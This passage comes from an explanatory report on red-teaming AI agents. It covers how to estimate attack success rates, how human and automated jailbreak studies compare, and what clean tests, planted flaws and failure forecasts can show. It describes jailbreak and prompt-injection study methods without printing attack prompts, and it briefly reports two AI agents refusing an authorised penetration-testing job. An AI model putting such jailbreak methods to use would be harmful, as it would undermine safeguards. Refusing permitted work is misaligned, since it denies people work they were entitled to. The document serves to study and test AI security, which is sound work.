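| 600 at random, using only the human labels | ±1.8 |
| 600 at random, combined with the verdicts by PPI | ±1.2 |
| All 400 flagged and 200 unflagged, weighted | ±1.8 |
| 200 flagged and 400 unflagged, weighted | ±1.3 |
| 50 flagged and 550 unflagged, weighted | ±1.1 |
| Only responses on which two evaluators disagree | No estimate |
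| Only the most severe alerts | No estimate |

A reviewer who reads every alert has so little time left for unflagged responses that her estimate of the attack success rate (ASR) is no better than one from a plain random sample. She would get the best estimate by reviewing only about 50 alerts and using the rest of her time on unflagged responses. But checking alerts also gives the developers confirmed failures to fix, so reviewing 200 alerts and 400 unflagged responses is a reasonable compromise.

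Checking disagreements is a good way to find evaluator errors. The engineer runs a second evaluator on the old responses, as Erez and colleagues did with garak, and reads those that get different verdicts, since at least one verdict must be wrong. Disagreements can't show how often the evaluators are wrong overall, because both evaluators may miss the same successful attack.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. When Erez and colleagues had three language models vote on each response, the majority vote matched their reference labels 88.1% of the time, while the best single model matched them 89.3% of the time.

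Checking the most severe alerts first makes sense if the shop wants to protect its customers quickly. But the scanner's precision on those alerts may differ from its precision on the rest. Most of its alerts about stolen addresses might be right and most of its alerts about rude replies wrong, or the other way round.

Targeted checks can still be part of an estimate if the engineer also samples everything else. Suppose 30 of the 400 alerts are critical. She could read all 30, plus random samples of 100 of the other 370 alerts and 470 of the unflagged responses. In the estimate, each critical alert would count once, each of the other sampled alerts 3.7 times, and each sampled unflagged response about 20 times. The shop would get its most urgent findings first, and the estimated ASR would still cover the whole scan.

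## Do human testers find failures that automation misses?

The shop's engineer can't find a search miss such as the address leak by sampling her scan, however carefully she does it. Two people found that leak within four days. We can't tell from one case whether people usually find what scanners miss, and the scanner may also have found failures that the two testers would have overlooked.

Researchers set people and software to work on the same target and compare the results, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's failures that would show what each one missed. Published results differ on which does better, largely because the studies give people and software different amounts of time, money and freedom.

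### People who write scripts

The largest comparison favours automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 13 months of activity on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the site and also built the scanning agent that tested Llama Scout. In Crucible's challenges, the attacker tries to obtain a secret string, called a flag, so software can check whether the attack succeeded.

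The study covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Participants could type into a chat window or send messages from a program. The researchers labeled each session manual or automated using rules about speed and length, a trained classifier and two language models. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

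The 69.5% and 47.6% success rates are shares of user-challenge pairs, where one person working on three challenges makes three pairs. The paper sometimes calls them success rates of attempts, but only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. Of about 6,600 pairs, 347 (5.2%) involved automation, and the paper gives this same percentage as the share of users who automated.

In 187 of the 347 pairs, the user also worked by hand. Users generally had to set up their own scripts rather than run an off-the-shelf scanner. The study therefore compares people who used software with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about what an unguided scanner finds.

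The users also chose whether to automate, and those who wrote attack scripts were probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. The labelling rule counted sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so visitors who tried a few messages and left became manual failures. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a challenge. But the same rule counted anyone who found the flag in three messages as a manual success, so its net effect is unclear.

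Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain the gap between manual and automated success rates, though Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard challenges, which could distort the comparison. The paper lists the success rates for each challenge and the share of users who automated. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Skill and persistence are more likely explanations.

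People working by hand did better on the other five challenges, but no more than about 20 users used automation on any of them, and on one only about two did. The five show no obvious pattern. In the Squeeze series, for example, automation did better on the first challenge and people did better on the next two.

The paper concludes that people have an advantage in creative reasoning and often solve problems faster when they succeed. Its figures for speed are unreliable, though. It says manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but its medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes make them almost eight times faster. It also reports a manual solving time for a challenge called Popcorn, although its table shows no manual successes on that challenge. As the researchers point out, users are also unlikely to script a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so the quick solutions will mostly be manual.

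The flags may have helped automation too. A script can try hundreds of variations and stop when the flag appears, which it couldn't do if somebody had to judge each reply.

### Many people against one program

Two other studies found that people did better, and in both the human side had advantages that the software lacked.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human testers with six automated attacks against four defences built on a small Llama model. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Testers from Scale AI had up to 30 minutes each to get the model to comply with a request. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second one started again from scratch. A reviewer checked the claimed successes, another tester tried again if the reviewer rejected one, and GPT-4o made a final check.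 For the automated attacks, the researchers counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

The researchers tested three defences against both human and automated attacks, and people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher. People also broke the fourth defence, a closed product called Cygnet, on 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but the two tests were too different to compare directly.

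The human testers could use several turns, but each automated attack had only one. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so much of their advantage may come from the multi-turn format. Scanners such as PyRIT can now run multi-turn attacks too, so the study mainly shows what the tools of 2024 missed. Li and colleagues say that their comparison is not one-to-one and doesn't show that human red teaming is superior.

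The second study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested agents that use tools. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in which an agent handles tasks such as email, messages and travel bookings. The researchers held an online contest with cash prizes and more than 500 participants, and ran an automated search attack on some of the same tasks. The contest and the search attack overlapped in 29 scenarios, each combining a model with a defence. The search attack could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

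At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in 20 (69%). But this compares the combined results of many people with one run of the search attack. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than it.

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

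- Contestants range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same thing over and over, so an average contestant may look worse than a program.
- A program can make far more attempts than a person and still be quicker, which makes the number of attempts a poor measure of effort.
- Many people attacked each scenario independently, but the program had only one run and couldn't restart.
- People put more effort into some scenarios than others.

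Running the program only once could account for much of the difference. If its failures were due to chance alone, at least one of four independent runs would succeed in about 99% of the scenarios, but more runs would not help if the program was incapable of succeeding in the nine scenarios it failed. The researchers saw large differences between runs and expect repeating the search to help significantly.

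Human attackers may also become less successful as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Models with better scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, were better attackers. Success dropped sharply when the target scored higher than the attacker. The researchers then treated a human attacker as a model with a fixed score of 89.8% and extrapolated the trend to predict that people will succeed less and less often against future models.

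No person attacked anything in that study, so the forecast holds only if exam scores measure how well people attack. The forecast also holds people's ability constant, although they can learn new methods and use better tools. Exam scores didn't fully predict how well the targets resisted. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

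### What an expert adds to a search

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is more even because the expert and the software used the same materials. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled 500 by hand, choosing blocks that tend to work in practice. Both sets had to cover the 23 main attack strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't concentrate on a few favourites.

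The same software then tested both sets in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyber, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The last stage tested it on all 72 requests in the domain, using FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one of the five domains. The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the rates are easier to compare than the totals.

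| Target | Random: universal jailbreaks in 1,000 | Rate | Expert: universal jailbreaks in 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A combination the expert chose was about 12 times as likely to produce a universal jailbreak for Grok and 26 times as likely for Gemini. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in several domains. FAR.AI's evaluator misses some real jailbreaks, so these counts may all be low, but its errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

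Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively, and did not uncover qualitatively different ones. They calculated the average success rate of each set in ten cases, covering the two weaker models in five domains each. For each set, they then ranked the cases from most to least vulnerable. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean they were identical.

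The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If one model were more vulnerable than the other in every domain under both methods, and the order of the domains within each model were pure chance, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76. The correlation also compares whole domains, so it would be high if both sets did best in cyber, even if they used quite different jailbreaks there. Neither set could reveal a weakness that needs a technique outside the 67 building blocks.

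In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues found that Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences, but human attackers defeated it more often. The automated results for Cygnet came from its developers' own tests, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking of defences can change when people attack.

FAR.AI's expert also did a much narrower job than the shop's two testers. The expert wrote the list and software ran it, so the expert couldn't notice an odd reply and try something new. The experiment therefore measures what an expert already knows about good attacks. Some of that knowledge could probably be automated. The random search had already shown which building blocks raised the success rate, and the expert used several of those far more often. A program could use the same data to favour the same blocks.

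The expert did no better than chance against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the experiment excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against well-defended models. A person in the conversation, or a program that adapts, might make the most difference against such models.

### What each side overlooked

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of failures that only the humans or only the AI agents found. The agents were testing an ordinary computer network, so the study is only indirect evidence about tests of AI systems. The researchers gave ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines, and counted up to ten hours of each tester's work. They scored every finding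 for severity and technical difficulty, with extra credit for exploiting a weakness instead of only confirming it.

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, splits the job among several language models and checks findings before submitting them. One of its two versions used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and came second overall with nine valid findings. The other used only GPT-5 and beat half of the professionals with six valid findings. The winner was a person who had explored the network from outside before the official start. Most of the older agents did worse than most of the people, and two refused to do the job.

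Ten people are too few for a significance test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranking could easily change with another group. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-access page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands and has trouble with graphical pages, reported some minor faults in that software and moved on. The professionals gave up on an older server because its outdated login page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they didn't need a browser, using a weakness that none of the ten people found.

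These misses reflect differences in tools more than in creativity or intelligence. A person with a text-based tool could have reached the old server, and Lin and colleagues expect agents that can use graphical pages better to overcome many of ARTEMIS's problems.

The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each weakness at least once, though not with every level of hint. The researchers conclude that the agent could usually carry out an attack but often didn't recognise where to look. A human tester who points an agent at a suspicious part of the system could therefore find more than either would alone.

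Nobody solved Popcorn or Deeptweak, two of the 30 challenges on Crucible, without automation. One of the Squeeze challenges had only manual solutions. But only about four people tried Popcorn purely by hand, and only about two automated that Squeeze challenge, so only Deeptweak offers much of a comparison. About 17 people tried Deeptweak by hand and all failed, while nine of the roughly 16 who automated succeeded.

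### Per attempt, per hour and per dollar

Whether people or automated tools do better can depend on the unit of comparison. People probably do better than scripts per attempt on Crucible, because automated sessions included many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, since they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. The size of the human advantage per attempt is therefore unknown.

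The share of attempts that succeed is also a poor measure of security when anyone can take part. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, contestants attacked each task with and without a defence. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a model and a defence, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence on than with it off. The defences are unlikely to have helped attackers that often. More probably, different people attacked the two versions, or they tried harder on one of them.

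A scanner can make many attempts with little effort, so time may be a fairer measure than the number of attempts. In the Scale AI study, the average successful attack on Cygnet took 16.5 minutes, not counting time spent on failed attacks. If one tester spent the full half-hour on each failed request, people spent about 29 minutes for every success, and longer when a second or third tester stepped in. Dreadnode's scan of Llama Scout was far faster, but it had a different target and no person had confirmed its results.

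The network test is a better comparison because people and agents had the same target and the same ten hours. But ARTEMIS could run up to eight helper agents at once, so it could do several hours of work in one hour.

| | Average professional | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 7.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Valid findings | 6.9 | 9 | 6 |
| Share valid | 97% | 82% | 55% |
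| Cost per hour | $60 | $59 | $18 |
| Cost per valid finding | $87 | $66 | $30 |

The paper's figure for a professional penetration tester is $60 an hour, but the study paid each participant $2,000, which comes to about $290 per valid finding if each worked ten hours. A company that hires a consultancy may well also pay more than the tester's wage.

The paper's summary mentions second place and the $18 hourly cost close together, but they belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost almost as much per hour as a professional. ARTEMIS's costs also exclude pay for the person who watched it throughout and could stop it. If that person had earned $60 an hour, each valid finding would have cost about $130 with either version, compared with $87 for the professional. Somebody also had to reject five false findings from the GPT-5 version and two from the other.

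For FAR.AI's jailbreaks, whether random search or an expert is cheaper depends on how many are needed. Timm and colleagues estimate that random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for somebody who already has their tools. An attacker who needs only one would have little reason to hire an expert. Finding 385 for Grok at that price would cost about $22,000, so the expert was probably the cheaper way to find that many, although the paper doesn't give the expert's hours or pay.

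A developer has little use for 385 jailbreaks if one repair would stop most of them. All 385 come from the same 67 building blocks, so they may represent far fewer distinct weaknesses, just as the shop's twelve unauthorised refunds were a single finding. Because FAR.AI didn't group its jailbreaks by cause, its experiment can't show whether the expert found more weaknesses or only more ways to exploit the same ones.

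The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study submitted 69 valid findings, which covered 49 distinct weaknesses. Most of the professionals found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. An average tester found seven, so a client who hired just one would have missed about 85% of what the group found. The network was large and the testers had only ten hours, so a small application would probably show more overlap. But if the shop's two testers found only one address leak in a week, that is weak evidence that a third tester, or a scanner pointed at the fields they didn't try, would find nothing else.

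## What does a test that found nothing show?

Suppose the shop fixes the address leak and the refund flaw, and the engineer scans the support agent again with 1,000 attempts. The scanner raises about 20 alerts, which is how many to expect from an evaluator with a 2% false-positive rate even if every attack fails. She checks the alerts and rejects them all, so the scan has found nothing.

An agent may still have flaws after a test finds none. Several methods can put an upper bound on how common those flaws are or estimate how many remain, but each relies on an assumption about what the test left out.

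### The rule of three

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer can work out the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.3%. If the true attack success rate (ASR) were higher than that, more than 95% of such scans would include at least one success, so she can say with 95% confidence that the ASR is below 0.3%.

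This assumes that the evaluator catches every success. If it catches only 75%, an attempt produces a detected success with probability 0.75p. The scan then shows that 0.75p is below 0.3%, so p is below 0.4%.

For small samples, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI systems, found no errors in 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, where 3/n would give 15%. This limit was within the study's preset tolerance of 20%, but according to the paper, it guarantees nothing about kinds of component that were not tested.

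A clean result can rule out common failures much more easily than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would pass a test by luck. The smallest test in this table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined:

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
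|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%. A test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful replies is good evidence for the claim, because that result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. If the claimed fall is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence.

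The engineer's attempts may also not be independent, since she tried 100 attacks ten times each. Kaur recommends a standard correction for related prompts:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.1, her 1,000 attempts count as about 526 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.6%. If repeating an attack always gave the same result, the attempts would count as only 100, and the limit would be 3%. The correction is an approximation, but it shows why a report should include the number of different attacks used in a scan.

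### Attackers choose and repeat

The 0.3% limit applies to the mix of attacks that the scanner sends, but a real attacker can use a different mix. If one attack in a million always works, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Kaur argues that a clean result places no upper limit on failures in real use unless something links the test prompts to the prompts people will send. For example, the 95% interval for the success rate of FAR.AI's random search against Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 1.1% to 2.8%, but nobody could have used that to predict the expert's 46.2%.

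Attackers can also try again. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At the 0.3% success rate that the clean scan couldn't rule out, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Repeating a single attack may help much less. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works 1% of the time, in which case 100 tries of any one of them would succeed at least once 63% of the time. It could also mean that one attack in 100 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one at random and tries it 100 times then still has only a 1% chance of success.

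*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates how success rates vary between harmful requests. It tries each request a few times, fits a statistical distribution to the results and uses that to predict success after many more tries. Some attack methods improve faster with repetition than others, so their ranking after one try can reverse after many.

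Such predictions depend on the evaluator and on the set of requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which tested repeated attempts on mid-sized open models, found that success didn't follow one fixed power law, contrary to most earlier work. A blind human audit also found that only 14% of the jailbreaks one judge reported on a small Qwen model were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier reported. With enough attempts, a judge with this many false positives will report a success against almost any model.

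### FAR.AI's $14,200

FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on this result, Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists.

None of 1,000 random combinations was universal, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 combinations are. At that rate, an attacker testing combinations in random order would need to try about 334 on average to find a universal one. The $14,200 price is 334 times the cost of testing one combination, which implies about $43 per test.

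This is a lower limit on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. At a rate of three in 1,000, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the first 100 combinations, which would cost about $4,300. Half of all attackers would find one for less than about $9,800.

The cost per combination is also doubtful. Timm and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One runs the full test of 103 requests on every combination. The other first screens each combination with eight requests and drops the weak ones. For chemical weapons, screening cuts the estimated cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $307. Yet the $14,200 is the same for both attackers, both models and all five domains, and Timm and colleagues don't explain why.

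If $14,200 is the price of running the full test every time, each request costs about 41 cents, and an attacker who dropped nearly every combination after eight requests would spend only about $1,100 on average. FAR.AI's cost data could settle whether the $14,200 figure assumes full runs.

The calculation also assumes random search. The expert tried 500 combinations and found no universal jailbreak for these two models either, but 500 failures show only that the expert's success rate is below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, the average search would be half as long and cost about $7,100, plus the expert's pay.

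FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so its experiment doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker would pay more or less than $14,200. Such attacks may succeed where fixed ones fail, but each needs its own search against the live model, which Timm and colleagues say is much more expensive.

The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the price, because the order stayed the same whichever settings the researchers used in the cost formula.

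### Planted flaws

When two human testers find nothing in a week, the result is harder to interpret than a scan that finds nothing. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. With one unsuccessful trial, the exact formula shows only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time.

The result is more informative if the shop knows how often these testers find real flaws. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the problem. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which makes it weak evidence of safety even though the testers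 still break 90% of unsafe models.

The shop can similarly plant flaws. A developer makes a private copy of the support agent and adds 20 weaknesses, such as a refund tool that skips an approval check. The testers don't know what the weaknesses are or where to find them. If they find 14, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%.

Planted flaws can also be used to estimate the number of natural flaws. If the testers find 70% of the planted flaws and seven natural ones, and natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 7 / 0.70 = 10 natural flaws in total, so about three remain undiscovered. The uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of about 8 to 15 for the total.

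The estimate's weakness is that it assumes planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Developers tend to plant flaws they already understand, and testers are likely to look for the same kinds. If testers find natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, they find 35% of the natural flaws. The total would then be 20 natural flaws, with 13 unfound.

Planting many flaws at once can cause the opposite error. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files of ordinary code with known numbers of vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. The paper describes the models as effectively giving up after a few. A tool with this weakness could do worse on a copy with 20 planted flaws than on the real agent. Planting a few flaws in each of several copies would reduce the problem.

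### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture doesn't require planted flaws. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of defects from the overlap between what independent inspectors find.

Suppose human testers find 20 flaws in an application and a scanner finds 50, with ten in common. The people found ten of the scanner's 50, or 20%. If they found 20% of all flaws, their 20 flaws imply a total of 100:

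estimated total = (20 × 50) / 10 = 100

Together the two searches found 60 different flaws (20 + 50 − 10) out of an estimated 100 (20 × 50 ÷ 10), so about 40 remain. Chance affects the estimate a lot when the overlap is small. With seven flaws in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 143, and with 13 it would be 77.

The formula assumes that finding a flaw one way doesn't make it more or less likely that the other search finds it too. That fails if some flaws are easy for both. This invented application would produce almost exactly the same counts, but it has 250 flaws:

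| | Flaws that exist | People find | Scanner finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 16 | 30 | about 10 |
| Hard | 200 | 4 | 20 | about 0 |
| **Total** | **250** | **20** | **50** | **about 10** |

The simple estimate would still be 100 flaws in total, with 40 unfound, when 190 are actually unfound. Almost all the flaws found by both searches are easy ones, so the overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

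The estimate is too high if each search covers a different area. If the scanner attacks through the chat window while the people concentrate on account fields, only two flaws might be found by both. The formula would then give a total of 500 even if the application had only 100 flaws. If no flaw is found by both, the formula gives no answer. If neither search touches a part of the application, such as email attachments, the counts contain no information about the flaws there.

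The shop also has to count flaws the same way in both searches. If the scanner lists the refund weakness 12 times and the people list it once, the shop has to group the alerts by cause before it compares the two counts.

Even a correct count of defects doesn't measure the risk to users. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

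### When to stop looking

Testers can also judge what remains undiscovered by how quickly they are still finding new weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this rate as the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. Suppose the shop's testers find six distinct weaknesses in their first 20 hours, three in the next 20, one in the next 20 and none in the last 20. The graph of total weaknesses found against hours worked, called a discovery curve, flattens at ten.

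The flattening curve suggests that these testers would find little more by continuing the same way. But it may also flatten because they are tired or busy writing up their findings. The ten professionals in the network test had varied findings, which suggests that the curve may rise again when someone with different skills joins.

Testers can estimate the chance of finding a new type of failure more precisely by counting the types they have seen exactly once. They nearly missed each of these, so a long list suggests that they missed others. If five types appeared exactly once in 1,000 test conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is about 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

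Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect the test missed. The estimate is too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a particular test. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. A shop that wants a safe upper bound has to add a margin for random variation.

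The limit also has to allow for repeated checking. If the engineer recalculates after every conversation and stops as soon as the number looks good, she will tend to stop when it looks good by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that remains valid no matter when she stops.

The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each session that it won't reveal a new type of failure. The odds are fair if the chance of a new type is exactly 10%, and against the gambler if it is higher. As long as the chance is still 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So once the gambler has $20, the tester can stop and say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

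The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 types of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to get below 10%. When they used an automated labeller and checked only some of its labels, they had to check just 896 labels but needed 8,943 sessions. Most of these failures were probably ordinary coding mistakes and not security problems, and 10% is a loose limit. Still, a few dozen sessions are probably too few to show that an agent has no undiscovered types of failure.

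These estimates assume that the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. An attacker who deliberately looks for new kinds of failure breaks that assumption.

### Forecasting rare failures

A scan that records only successes and failures loses information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

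They start with the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful output, which can be above zero even if the model refused every time during the test. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Then they take the ten riskiest prompts and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

To forecast the riskiest prompt among 90,000, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

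The researchers tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer.

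Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. They checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The straight line may bend beyond the test data, or real use may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about 100.

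One proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, though a customer can't retrain a supplier's model. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

Small probabilities are also difficult for outsiders to measure. The shop's engineer tried each attack ten times, but an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all ten tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs, but it needs the model's weights, which providers of commercial models usually keep private.

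### Failures found after release

Real use provides a later check on a clean test. Suppose the repaired support agent handles 20,000 conversations in its first month, and the shop's logs show 200 address leaks, a rate of 1%. If the scan had sampled similar conversations, the chance of finding no leaks in 1,000 attempts would have been about 0.004%. Bad luck is a very poor explanation for the clean result, so the scan was probably testing the wrong things. If the logs had shown only 20 leaks, a rate of 0.1%, that chance would have been 37%, and the clean scan would be compatible with the logs.

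The engineer can learn more by replaying each leak against the version she tested. If that version also leaks, the flaw existed during her test, and she can search the old logs to see whether the scanner never triggered it or the evaluator missed it. If it doesn't leak after repeated attempts, a later update probably introduced the flaw. She needs a saved copy of the old version, which she may be unable to get if the provider has replaced the model.

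A month without complaints is weaker evidence, because somebody who steals addresses has no reason to report it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also note that a bug report doesn't record how many users encountered the defect. The shop therefore has to search its own records for leaks and unauthorised refunds instead of counting complaints. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking how close live prompts come to causing a failure, so that a developer can update the forecast before one occurs.

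Later tests by other people can also show the limits of a clean result. The developers of the Cygnet defence reported no successful automated attacks, but human testers later broke it.

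## What should a test report contain?

After two scans, a week of human testing and two repairs, the shop has plenty of logs but no report it could give a customer's security team. That team didn't see the work, so it needs one it can check. The engineer can start by recording each finding, then build the report from those records.

### Recording one finding

The refund flaw is a useful example because a scanner flagged it, a person confirmed it and a developer repaired it. The record might look like this, with invented dates and release numbers:

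| Field | Entry for the refund flaw |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Support agent, release 14, with the exact model version, system prompt, tools and temperature |
| Dates | Found on May 4, repaired on May 11, retested on May 12 |
| Evidence | Transcripts, tool calls and payment records for every run |
| Success rate | Money moved in 3 of 20 new sessions (15%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 36%) |
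| Evaluator | A language-model judge raised the alert, and payment records settled it. In this scan, the scanner's evaluator flagged 2.1% of failed attacks and missed 20% of successful ones |
| Validation | The shop's engineer repeated the attack after seeing the judge's verdict, and traced 12 alerts to one cause |
| Harm in this shop | A customer can get a refund above $20 without staff approval |
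| Severity | Medium on the shop's four-level scale, because the loss can't exceed the price of the purchase |
| Repair | The refund software looks for the approval in the staff system |
| Retest | No successes in 40 repeats, and legitimate refunds still work |

A test report should include the definition of success alongside the success rate. The agent announced a refund in eight of the 20 sessions, so judging success from the chat alone would have given a rate of 40% instead of 15%. The report should also identify the system on which the evaluator's error rates were measured, because rates from another system may not apply.

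The tester has to collect most of this while the test is running. If she didn't log a tool call or the temperature, she can't recover it later, especially if the provider has since replaced the model. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute lists record keeping during the attacks as a separate step from reporting.

The full record contains working attacks, so the shop shouldn't publish it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

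### Rating severity

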